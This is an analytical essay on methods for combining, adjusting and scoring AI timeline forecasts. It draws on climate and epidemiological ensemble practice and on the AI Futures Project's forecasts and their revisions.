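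The hot models show why a forecaster needs evidence from outside the ensemble. If a third of the models share a fault in how they simulate clouds, comparing the models with each other cannot reveal which group is wrong. The IPCC could use temperature records and evidence from past climates to decide.

A timeline ensemble can also acquire hot members, for example if several teams copy one assumption about how quickly AI will speed up research. The forecaster can remove a model that has already failed, such as the S-curve whose ceiling Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded. Dropping a model because its date looks extreme is riskier. That narrows the ensemble around the forecaster's existing view, and the model may be extreme because it includes something the others leave out.

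### Equal or fitted weights

A forecaster can give bad models less weight instead of removing them. But economists have repeatedly found that weights fitted to past accuracy often do no better than equal weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because it seems obvious that fitted weights should do better.

Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 12 months, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are 68% on the first and 32% on the second, which give the combined forecast a typical error of 9.3 months. Equal weights give 9.5 months. If a short track record makes the second forecast look better and the forecaster reverses the best weights, the typical error rises to 10.1 months. Compared with equal weights, the reversed weights add almost three times as much error as the best weights remove.

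The problem gets worse when the forecasts are similar. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights in this example are 129% and −29%, which means subtracting part of the second forecast. A forecaster with a few past cases doesn't know the correlation precisely enough to set weights like these.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams into an ensemble. For deaths over the next four weeks, the ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models. The Hub first took an equally weighted average of the teams' forecasts and later switched to their median, so it achieved this without fitted weights. A few extreme forecasts cannot move the median very far. In the earlier example, adding the model that predicts 150 months moves the mean from 40.2 to 67.6 months but the median only from 37.5 to 47.8.

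Fitted weights can predict better than equal weights when there is enough relevant data. Greene, Goddard and Lall fitted weights for a set of climate models to twentieth-century regional temperatures, and their combination predicted better than the unweighted mean. Estevez Moya and colleagues could also test every network many times on the system it would have to forecast. But Manski notes that even in climate science, nobody has shown that matching historical data well implies skill in predicting the future climate.

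Timeline forecasters have no past arrivals to fit weights to, so equal weights are a reasonable default for models that differ in their main assumptions, with near copies sharing one weight. An ensemble of timeline models won't necessarily be as accurate as the COVID ensemble just because it uses the same formula. The Hub's teams forecast a few weeks ahead for every state and could compare each forecast with the outcome soon afterwards.

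### When to shrink or ignore the mean

Sometimes the members disagree so much that a forecaster would do better without their mean. Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, consider forecasts of how much the climate will change from today. They divide the size of the change by its uncertainty. In their simulations with ten independent models, the most accurate choice was to forecast no change when this ratio was below 0.74, to shrink the mean towards zero when it was between 0.74 and 2.02, and to use the mean unaltered when it was above 2.02.

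These thresholds are not a rule that anyone can apply directly, because the true change and its uncertainty are unknown. Jewson and Hawkins therefore also tried a standard statistical criterion that works with the estimated values. For n independent models, it favours using the mean when the ratio of the mean change to the spread is above:

√(exp(ln(n) / n) − 1)

This gives a threshold of 0.51 for ten models. The paper applies it to forecasts of British winter rainfall from 14 models, for which the threshold is 0.46. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.75, the ratio stayed below 0.46 until about 2025. Until then, a forecast of no change would have been better than the ensemble mean, even for someone who was sure that rainfall would change.

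Arrival dates have no natural zero, but a forecaster can shrink towards another baseline, such as a date from base rates. With an illustrative baseline of 60 months, the mean of the three example curves is 20 months earlier and their standard deviation is 13.6 months, so the ratio of that difference to the standard deviation is about 1.5. For ten independent models, that ratio would fall in the range where shrinking works best. Three related models give less information than ten independent ones, so the case for some shrinkage is stronger. Jewson and Hawkins also assume that the models are right on average, which nobody can assume for timelines.

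### A mean where no model is

The average of several possible futures may not itself be possible. In the experiment by Estevez Moya and colleagues, the forecasts had spread out along a curve after 28 steps, and their mean fell inside the bend, where the real system never goes. Rougier warns that in climate models, a blend of several valid atmospheric states may be physically impossible, which makes it a poor starting point for a detailed regional study.

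An ensemble mean can be accurate without being representative of its members. *Modelling Complexity* (Lucarini 2011) compares how 19 climate models simulate the strength of winter weather disturbances in the northern hemisphere, and how much it varies from year to year. The mean was close to the observed values, but almost none of the models were near the mean.

The same can happen with arrival dates. Suppose half of a forecaster's models predict arrival in 2028, and the other half assume a long government ban and predict 2040. The mean is 2034, a year that is unlikely under either group of models. A company that planned for 2034 would be six years late if AI arrived in 2028 and six years early if it arrived in 2040.

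Manski would keep the models separate. With two colleagues, he has applied a criterion called minimax regret to climate policy. For each policy and each model, they calculate how much worse the policy would do than the best available one if that model were right. They then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This method doesn't require weights on the models, which suits a field where nobody can justify them. But one extreme model can determine the choice, so someone still has to decide which models are credible enough to include.

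### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

The example ensemble's fourth member never reaches the milestone, so the four have no mean date. Substituting a distant date does not help, because the mean then depends on the date we choose. The equally weighted mean is 27.5 years if we enter "never" as 100 years, and about 250 years if we enter it as 1,000.

A linear pool of the members' probabilities avoids this problem. The error identity still holds if we count an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and use the same weights throughout. With the weights from the previous section, the pool gives a 45% chance that the milestone arrives within three years. If it does, the pool's squared error is 0.30, compared with a weighted average of 0.37 for the members. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.20 and 0.28.

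For one yes-or-no event, however, the pool can never beat every member. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so all the members' probabilities err in the same direction, and their average can't be closer to the outcome than the closest member is. The accelerating curve, at 79%, scores best if the milestone arrives within three years, and the "never" curve scores best if it doesn't.

Scoring the forecasts at several dates can put the pool first, but doesn't always. Suppose the milestone arrives after 45 months, and we add up the squared errors for the forecasts at three, five and ten years. The constant curve scores 0.24, the slowing curve 0.25, the pool 0.29, the accelerating curve 0.62 and the "never" curve 2. The pool does worse than two members, but much better than the members' weighted average score of 0.53.

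This is a more realistic benefit to expect from pooling than the one seen in climate science and epidemiology. Those ensembles could beat nearly all their members because they forecast many places or weeks, and different models did well on different ones. The three dates here all depend on the same arrival, so they amount to little more than one test. A timeline forecaster pools mainly to avoid relying entirely on the worst model, and gives up the chance of having picked the best.

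## Allowing for what no model includes

A linear pool protects a forecaster from relying on the worst model on the list, but not from an omission that all the models share. None of the example's four curves includes a war, a new law or a better training method, and the pool's 45% chance of arrival within three years leaves them out too. So the range can be too narrow even when the models disagree widely.

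Some events that models omit would delay the milestone. Developers might run short of useful training data, governments might restrict large training runs, or companies might agree to pause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are among the few who put numbers on such events. Their probabilities of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depression multiply to 38%, which cuts the probability left after their technical steps by more than three-fifths. Their risk estimates may be too high, but a model that omits these risks effectively sets them to zero. Other omissions make a forecast too late. For example, a training method that needed far less data could bring the milestone forward, and a trend fitted to past methods would not predict it.

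Models can also share a flaw in their data. Naam points out that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. All four example curves start from a horizon of 3 hours measured on such tasks. If the horizon for real work is a few minutes, the three curves that reach the milestone all reach it too early.

### Adding a discrepancy term

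Model discrepancy is the gap between a model run with its best parameter values and the real world. Kennedy and O'Hagan set out the standard treatment in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Leaving out a scaling constant, their equation is:

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy between the model and reality is unknown, so it gets its own probability distribution, which the data then narrow. Leaving it out amounts to assuming the model is perfect, and more data then produce a tighter range around parameter values that merely compensate for what the model lacks. For example, no constant doubling time fits METR's record both before 2024 and since. More measurements from both periods would make the overall doubling time of 196 days look more certain, but it would still be wrong for each period.

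A forecaster needs to estimate how far a model will differ from the real world in the future, but past data can reveal only past discrepancy. The Met Office faced this problem in UKCP09, its 2009 climate projections for the UK. It took about a dozen climate models from other centres and treated each as if it were the real world. It then looked for the parameter values that brought its own model closest to each one, and used the remaining mismatch as a sample of the discrepancy.

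In the example, suppose a forecaster has only the constant-doubling model and tunes it to match the first year of growth on the accelerating curve. The model then has a doubling time of 3.5 months and predicts the milestone after 33 months, eight months later than on the accelerating curve. If the forecaster instead tunes it to the first year of the slowing curve, it predicts the milestone after 41 months, 17 months too early. Errors of roughly this size are a sensible starting point for the discrepancy in a date about three years away.

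Neither curve includes a government ban, so comparing them doesn't show how much delay a ban would add. UKCP09 has the same limitation, because comparing climate models with each other can't reveal an error they all share.

### Widening the spread

A simpler remedy is to widen the models' range. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2018) argues that climate models differ less than they should. Research groups have shared methods for years and tuned their models to the same past climate, and nobody has tested the models on data their developers had not seen. None of this suggests that the models are too warm or too cold, so the correction widens the forecast without moving its centre.

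They treat the models as correlated samples from the distribution of possible futures. If every pair has a correlation of r, the maximum-likelihood estimate is:

variance of the forecast = variance of the models / (1 − r)

The reason is similar to the one behind the correlation formula in the previous section. The models share a fraction r of their variance, and an error they all share doesn't make them disagree. The variance between models therefore reflects only the remaining 1 − r, and we have to divide it by 1 − r to recover the total.

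Here is the result for the three example curves that reach the milestone, using the logarithms of their arrival times and equal weights:

| Assumed correlation | 80% range for arrival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 to 59 months |
| 0.5 | 20 to 71 months |
| 0.75 | 16 to 91 months |
| 0.99 | 2 weeks to 258 years |

Jewson and Hawkins tried correlations from 0 to 0.75 on 15 models' forecasts of British temperature. They admit that they have no real idea of the right value and that it could be as high as 0.99. They say they have replaced an arbitrary inflation of the spread with an arbitrary choice of correlation. To estimate the correlation, climate centres would have to retune their models on data up to 1980, then 1985 and so on, and compare the resulting forecasts with what happened by 2010. That would give only four test cases for forecasts 15 years ahead, and AI timeline forecasters have none, because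 the event they are forecasting has not happened yet.

The formula still helps by making the assumption explicit. A forecaster who publishes the unstretched range is assuming that r is zero, which is hard to defend for models that all use METR's data. Jewson and Hawkins also give a second version that widens only the differences between models. It leaves natural variation in the weather alone, since it is reasonable to assume that the models do not share that variation.

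The IPCC makes a similar correction by judgement. For its 2013 report, it took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the climate models' projections of global temperature. This range nominally contains 90% of the probability, but the IPCC called it only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming by late this century.

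If we read "likely" as exactly 66% and apply the same discount to the example's constant curve, its 80% range widens from 21–68 months to 14–103 months.

The IPCC's 2007 report put the likely range of warming at 40% below to 60% above the models' mean. It extended the range further upward partly because many of the models left out the fact that a warmer world absorbs less carbon dioxide, which adds to warming. Many of the omissions in timeline models also have a direction, and widening a forecast equally on both sides ignores this.

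### Reserving probability for "none of these"

Stretching a distribution cannot add a possibility that it lacks. For that, a forecaster can set aside some probability, u, for the case in which every model on the list is badly wrong. If F(t) is the pooled probability of arrival by date t, the forecast becomes:

(1 − u) × F(t) + u × G(t)

G(t) is the probability of arrival by date t if all the models fail. It is hard to estimate because it covers futures that none of the forecaster's models can produce. One option is to use base rates for research programmes. Cotra similarly assigned 10% to the possibility that all her anchors were far too low.

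The forecaster can also leave G unspecified and report how much it could change the answer. Since G(t) must be between 0 and 1, the answer lies between (1 − u) × F(t) and (1 − u) × F(t) + u. Manski derives the same bounds for surveys in which some people's answers are missing. The bounds are as wide as the share of answers that are missing, and collecting more answers of the same kind does not narrow them.

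With 10% in reserve, the example pool's chance of arrival within three years is between 41% and 51%. The median hardly depends on what the reserve contains, ranging only from 36 to 43 months. The 80th percentile ranges from 5.6 to 10.5 years, so a forecaster who gives a single date for it is making an assumption about G, perhaps without realizing it.

The reserve covers futures that nobody on the team has modelled, including some in which the milestone arrives early, so it should not duplicate the weight on "never". In the example, that weight comes from a specific model in which growth levels off at 1,000 hours.

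### How the AI Futures forecasters adjusted their model

The remaining option is to adjust a model's dates by judgement. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, two of the project's forecasters published the model's results using their own parameters, then a separate forecast that also took into account everything else they believed.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, which lengthened the wait until the median by about a third and the wait until the 90th percentile by about 60%.

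His main reason was the chance of unknown mistakes. He had also allowed for these with the earlier *AI 2027* model, whose two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave 2030 because, as he writes in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he put some weight on the model being "confused". By December he thought 2030 had been closer to the truth than the model's medians. He made a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

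Lifland's other reason was that the model does not treat data as a separate bottleneck. He guessed that modelling it separately would lengthen timelines a little, at least where developers cannot rely fully on AI-generated data.

He instead moved the model's median a year and a half earlier for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model omits the automation of chip design and of the wider economy, and he expected both to speed up progress after coding is automated. Adding the same delay to every output as a precaution would have moved this median in the wrong direction.

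Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution at both ends. He gave a 9% chance that AI progress would take off by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Given the progress of the previous five years, he felt that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, but he distrusted this intuition and mostly deferred to the model. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, which had recently sped up. He suspected that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and would soon have to slow down. He also had private information pointing to earlier dates, but he still chose a later one, largely to err on the side of caution.

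Readers can argue with most of these reasons, but they cannot assess the private information. A forecaster who relies on it can at least say whether it made their date earlier or later, and by roughly how much.

### Can anyone check a judgemental shift?

Later revisions give some evidence about Lifland's two shifts. After the first, corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved its dates later, as he had. After the second, the forecasts moved the other way, toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring of 2026, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. That milestone should come after the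 automated coder, because it requires AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for the automated coder was mid-2027. In eleven months, his central expectation has therefore moved to near the early edge of the 80% range he gave then. The comparison is rough, because the new forecast assumes no major slowdown. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see evidence this surprising, so this one case does not prove that the distribution was too narrow. It also does not prove that the shift was a mistake, since the milestone has not arrived.

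Evidence about the pace of progress has not settled the direction or the size of the correction either, and informed people still disagree about both. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which favoured later dates. By July, their preliminary estimate was 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's study of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. That is a different quantity from the one graded in February, so both findings may be right. Also in November, Naam concluded from real work at OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on benchmarks were much too optimistic and that the gap was growing.

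Because a judgemental shift cannot yet be verified, the forecaster should disclose it by publishing the model's result and the adjusted forecast side by side, with a reason and an approximate size for each part of the change. The AI Futures Project does much of this, and its table separates the most likely year, the median and the result with median parameters. It added the explanation after newspapers compared its old most likely year with the new model's output and reported the difference as a change of mind.

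An itemised list also prevents double counting. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) cited "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method when they added uplift and revenue to the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A forecaster who had been making an allowance for one of those weaknesses has to remove it once the model covers that weakness.

### Can small errors ruin a probability forecast?

All these remedies still produce a single distribution. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and two co-authors argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that even a tiny error in a model's equations can make its probabilities useless.

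"Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" describes a forecaster predicting the number of fish in a pond. The forecaster uses a simple equation that calculates next week's population from this week's, with population scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The true equation has a small extra term, but the two equations' results never differ by more than about 0.005 over a single step. The forecaster runs the model from many possible starting populations and calculates probabilities from the results. Within about eight steps, the forecast can put most of its probability where the true distribution has very little, and anyone who offers bets at the model's odds can expect to go broke.

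Varying an ensemble's starting points accounts for errors in the starting point, but here every member uses the wrong equation. Frigg and Smith, with David Stainforth, made a related criticism of UKCP09. They thought that the models could not support such detailed local probabilities for late this century, and that other climate models were a poor stand-in for reality when estimating the discrepancy between model and reality.

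Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that one carefully chosen equation does not show that small errors usually do so much damage. Besides, climate scientists want to know the typical conditions of a future decade, not the weather on a particular day. In the pond example, both equations produce nearly the same mix of high and low populations over the long run, so the forecaster would get the pond's equivalent of climate about right. Winsberg and two other co-authors later argued that no general mathematical result shows that this kind of breakdown is typical of non-linear models.

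For timeline models, Winsberg's side is right about the mathematics. These models mostly describe smooth growth, and small errors in their equations have gradual effects. In the research equation from earlier, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(m − β), so growth is steady if m equals β. If m is higher than β by 0.1, a 1,000-fold improvement takes 28% less time than under steady growth, and a million-fold improvement takes 46% less. If m is lower than β by 0.1, they take 44% and 116% more time. The error grows with the distance to the milestone, but the forecast doesn't suddenly become worthless at any point.

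That is limited comfort, because nobody has shown that the structural errors in timeline models are small. Leaving out a ban or a research breakthrough is a larger error than getting an equation slightly wrong. Frigg and Smith's warning about distant probabilities therefore also applies to AI timelines, though for a simpler reason than chaos.

### Planning without one distribution

titotal reaches a similar conclusion about *AI 2027* without the mathematics. Besides the technical objections to its curves, titotal thinks that even its wide ranges are severe underestimates, and that turning vague beliefs about AI into yearly probabilities will only cement overconfidence. People should instead choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would backfire if they turned out to be badly wrong. One reply was that this advice is hard to follow without at least a vague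 idea of how likely the various futures are. Almost any plan fails in some imaginable future.

Manski's minimax regret, described in the previous section, is one of several rules for planning without those probabilities. Before applying any of them, the decision maker discards every plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse.

Suppose a government agency must prepare for the milestone, and being caught unprepared would cost it 40 units. It can rush and be ready in six months at a cost of 30, work steadily and be ready in 48 months at a cost of 10, or do nothing. The table shows each plan's total cost under each curve, assuming the curve's central date is exactly right. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for that curve.

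| Plan | Accelerating (25 months) | Constant (37.5 months) | Slowing (58 months) | Never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steady | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

The maximin rule ranks plans only by their worst result, so it favours rushing, where the loss is never more than 30. Minimax regret favours the steady plan, whose largest regret is 20. If the agency can divide its budget, minimax regret may favour doing some of each, because splitting limits the loss from either mistake, as Manski shows.

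Neither rule uses any weights, so the steady plan would have the smallest maximum regret even if the agency were 95% sure of the accelerating curve. A third approach keeps a set of probability distributions and prefers one plan to another only if its expected cost is lower under every distribution in the set. This approach takes more account of the evidence, but it often does not settle which plan to choose.

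### Why state a distribution anyway

Manski's method can also miss possibilities that no model includes. He concedes that decision theory deals only with possibilities the decision maker can list. A ban that is missing from every model is missing from his table too. The method also counts every included model equally and ignores the rest, so a forecaster who thinks endless exponential growth is more plausible than a ceiling at 1,000 hours has no way to express this.

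Manski's strongest point is his criticism of "incredible certitude", in which researchers adopt assumptions they cannot defend in order to reach a precise answer. A smooth timeline curve can easily rest on such assumptions. But a forecaster can publish the curve together with its members, the reserve and the judgemental shifts, so that readers who reject the weights can apply their own or use Manski's rules. If the forecaster publishes only a list of models, most readers will still act on some probability, which they will have to estimate with less information than the forecaster has.

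Many decisions also need only a rough probability. In the agency's case, rushing has a lower expected cost than the steady plan if the chance of arrival within four years is above about 50%. In the example pool, that chance is 63%. With 10% in reserve, it is between 56% and 66%, and rushing still has the lowest expected cost whatever the reserve contains. But with equal weights on the four curves and no reserve, the chance falls to 49% and the three plans have almost the same expected cost. In that case, the agency should work on the weights or look for a cheaper way to be ready early before it pays for the rush.

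## Scoring a distribution before the milestone arrives

The example pool puts the chance that the milestone arrives within four years at 63%, and the agency wants to know how far to trust that number before it spends the money. People usually check a forecaster's probabilities by comparing many of them with what happened, but the milestone will provide at most one outcome.

### How little one arrival date shows

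Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome either 80% of the time, as they should, or only 60% of the time, and we think both are equally likely. If the milestone arrives inside the forecaster's range, the odds that the ranges are sound become 80 to 60, or a 57% probability. If it arrives outside, the odds become 20 to 40, or 33%. Even ten outcomes would not show for certain which is true, because a forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten right.

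A forecaster who publishes dates for ten AI milestones does not give us ten independent cases. If AI research goes faster than the forecaster expected, an automated coder, a superhuman researcher and superintelligence will probably all come early.

We can also plot a histogram of the percentiles at which outcomes fell, as with the climate ensembles. If the milestone arrives after 45 months, the histogram has one entry, at the 59th percentile of the example pool. With more milestones, scoring only those that have already arrived biases the histogram. Suppose six of a forecaster's 20 milestones arrive within three years. Those six are mostly the early ones, so they will tend to fall at low percentiles even if every distribution was sound. The other fourteen have to count too, although we know only a range of possible percentiles for each. If the example milestone hasn't arrived after three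 years, its outcome will fall between the 45th and 100th percentiles of the pool, and one remedy is to spread its entry evenly over that range.

### Scoring the probability for one date

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared error of the probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is:

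log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. They are also both proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes p but states q, their expected Brier score is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 45% but says 60%, perhaps to sound bolder, worsens their expected score from 0.2475 to 0.27.

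The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. Suppose the milestone has not arrived after three years. A forecaster who gave a 99% chance that it would arrive by then gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave 99.9% gets 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who gave 100% gets an infinite log score. The log score suits people who will act on a probability as if it were exact, but it may be too harsh for a forecaster whose model gives 100% only because nobody thought to include a ceiling.

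Neither score can be calculated without a stated probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027, which would make it one of the first prominent timeline forecasts to resolve. But Anthropic's probability is unclear, since only some statements by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sound like more than 50%. If the prediction fails, the Brier score would be 0.36 for a forecaster who meant 60% and 0.81 for one who meant 90%. The forecast could also resolve late if Anthropic keeps its most powerful systems internal.

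### Scoring the whole curve

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers every date at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − A(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by date t, and A(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The formula adds up the Brier scores for "arrived by date t" over all dates, so the result is in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the number of months by which that date is wrong.

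Any probability of "never" breaks this score. The pool's curve levels off at 90%, so after an arrival the pool still has a squared error of 0.01 in every later month, and the total grows without limit. The scorer therefore has to choose an end date. Here are the scores over the first ten years if the milestone arrives after 45 months:

| Forecast | CRPS over ten years |
|---|---|
| Constant | 5.3 months |
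| Linear pool | 7.3 months |
| Slowing | 9.0 months |
| Accelerating | 12.6 months |
| Never | 75 months |

When we scored the same outcome at only three dates, the slowing curve did slightly better than the pool, although the pool did clearly better over the whole curve. Someone who picks the dates after seeing the outcome can often choose which forecast wins, so the scoring rule and its end date should be public beforehand.

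### When nothing has happened yet

A forecaster can already score the part of the curve that has passed. After three years without the milestone, the log score is −ln(1 − F(3 years)), which is about 1.5 for the accelerating curve, 0.6 for the constant one, 0.2 for the slowing one and 0 for "never". But until the milestone arrives, this score always favours the later forecast. The "never" curve scores a perfect 0 until the day of arrival, then gets an infinitely bad score. Ranking timeline forecasters by their results so far on AGI would therefore put the most sceptical first, regardless of their skill.

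Non-arrival is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its size:

new weight of model k = w_k × (1 − F_k(t)) / (1 − F(t))

At three years, the accelerating curve gave a 21.3% chance that the milestone would not have arrived, so its weight of 30% contributes 0.064. The constant curve contributes 0.40 × 0.535, or 0.214, the slowing one 0.20 × 0.851, or 0.170, and "never" 0.100. These add up to 0.548, and dividing each by the total gives the weights in the third row:

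| Time without the milestone | Accelerating | Constant | Slowing | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 year | 29% | 41% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 years | 12% | 39% | 31% | 18% |
| 5 years | 3% | 23% | 36% | 38% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 88% |

A first year without the milestone changes almost nothing, because the pool gave arrival in that year only a 2% chance. A few months without it count heavily against short timelines only if the forecast gave arrival in those months a substantial probability.

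After ten years, "never" has 88% of the weight, although nobody has learned anything about a ceiling at 1,000 hours. Its weight rose because the other three curves failed. If the forecaster had included a curve that reaches the milestone after 20 years, much of that weight would have gone to it instead. Updating only redistributes probability among the models on the list, so it cannot reveal that a model is missing.

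The median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. The pool's median starts at 39 months after May 2026, or August 2029. If the milestone hasn't arrived after three years, the median is almost 59 months after May 2026, in the spring of 2031. The median remaining wait has still shrunk from 39 months to 23, and the chance of arrival within the next two years is 52%. A forecaster whose median moves later over the years may therefore be updating correctly rather than making excuses.

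The drift can be much stronger when the tail is long. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model in which AI improvements arrive at random, and each one speeds up the arrival of the next if a growth exponent is positive. Capability then reaches infinity at some finite date. If the exponent is unknown and may be close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the average wait is infinite even though the event is certain. Far out in such a tail, after t years without the event, the median remaining wait is another t years.

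Three years from now, a forecaster will know whether the milestone has arrived and will also have newer measurements of AI, which some member models may already have failed to predict. If the forecast assumed no government slowdown and governments did slow AI down, three years without the milestone would not be evidence against the forecast.

### Testing forecasts on nearer events

Since the milestone itself supplies so little evidence, forecasters can also score year-ahead predictions of benchmarks, revenue or the time horizon. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI company revenues, coding uplift and public opinion. These questions can resolve either way within months, so forecasts of a late arrival have no built-in advantage.

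Forecasts of AI progress have so far been wrong in both directions. Lifland says that he and the crowd of forecasters he compared himself with badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By July 2022 he had moved his AGI median from 2060 to about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. For 2025, forecasters as a group predicted more progress than there was, though Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises them not to change their views much because of it. Cotra found within two months that her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon was too low. Anyone who had adjusted every forecast to correct for the latest year's error would have adjusted in the wrong direction at least once.

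Skill at short-range forecasting may also be weak evidence of skill at long-range forecasting. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster benchmark progress, but it notes that the two views need not go together. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up. Both could forecast a year of benchmark results well, and those results would not show which of them is right about the milestone.

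The example model has the same gap. Suppose METR measures a horizon of exactly 192 hours in May 2028, as the constant curve predicts, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. That result would practically eliminate the accelerating curve, which predicted 1,245 hours. The curve with a ceiling at 1,000 hours predicted 161 hours, so its odds relative to the constant curve would fall by only 9%.

Even the test for acceleration can come late. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a steady arrival of new ideas from an accelerating one. If ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error either way, the number is approximately:

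(12 × z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

With their illustrative growth exponent of 0.39 and improvements of 10% each, ℓ is 0.037 and the observer needs about 29 ideas. Those ideas take an average of 11 months to arrive, out of the 17 months until capability becomes infinite. This observer knows the initial rate and sees every idea the moment it has an effect, while real observers see model releases and some of the papers. The example shows why a forecaster can't count on clear evidence of acceleration well before it matters, but its numbers are not a forecast of AI.

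### The grading of AI 2027

The fullest public grading of a timeline forecast is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, the project estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It raised the estimate to a preliminary 75% in July, then gave a range of 70% to 90% in August, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

The rise partly reflects changes in the grading. Between the two gradings, the authors dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside companies and with public models. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so reality is behind on that measure partly because it started from a lower level than they had thought.

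The August grading covers events as well as rates. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest numerical miss was on public interest in AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors chose, though they suspect the survey measures it poorly.

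A scenario is a single path without probabilities, so the scoring rules don't apply to it. A pace of 75% doesn't show whether the authors' 80% ranges were too narrow. Kokotajlo uses the pace to forecast that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. This assumes that the pace will hold through the part of the scenario in which AI causes most of the speedup, and the grading contains almost no evidence about that part.

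The authors chose the predictions, measures and weights for their own grading. They have published misses as well as hits, but an outside grader would still be better. Sarma and colleagues call for independent organisations to compare influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates, the way others do for climate and economic models.

### Where the AI Futures medians went

Forecast revisions also provide evidence, but only if the record distinguishes their causes. The dates below are for AGI, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are the January dates moved by the project's stated shift of about a year and a half.

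| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The *AI 2027* model and judgement |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model and judgement |
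| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | New measurements of AI |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Coding uplift and revenue added to the model |

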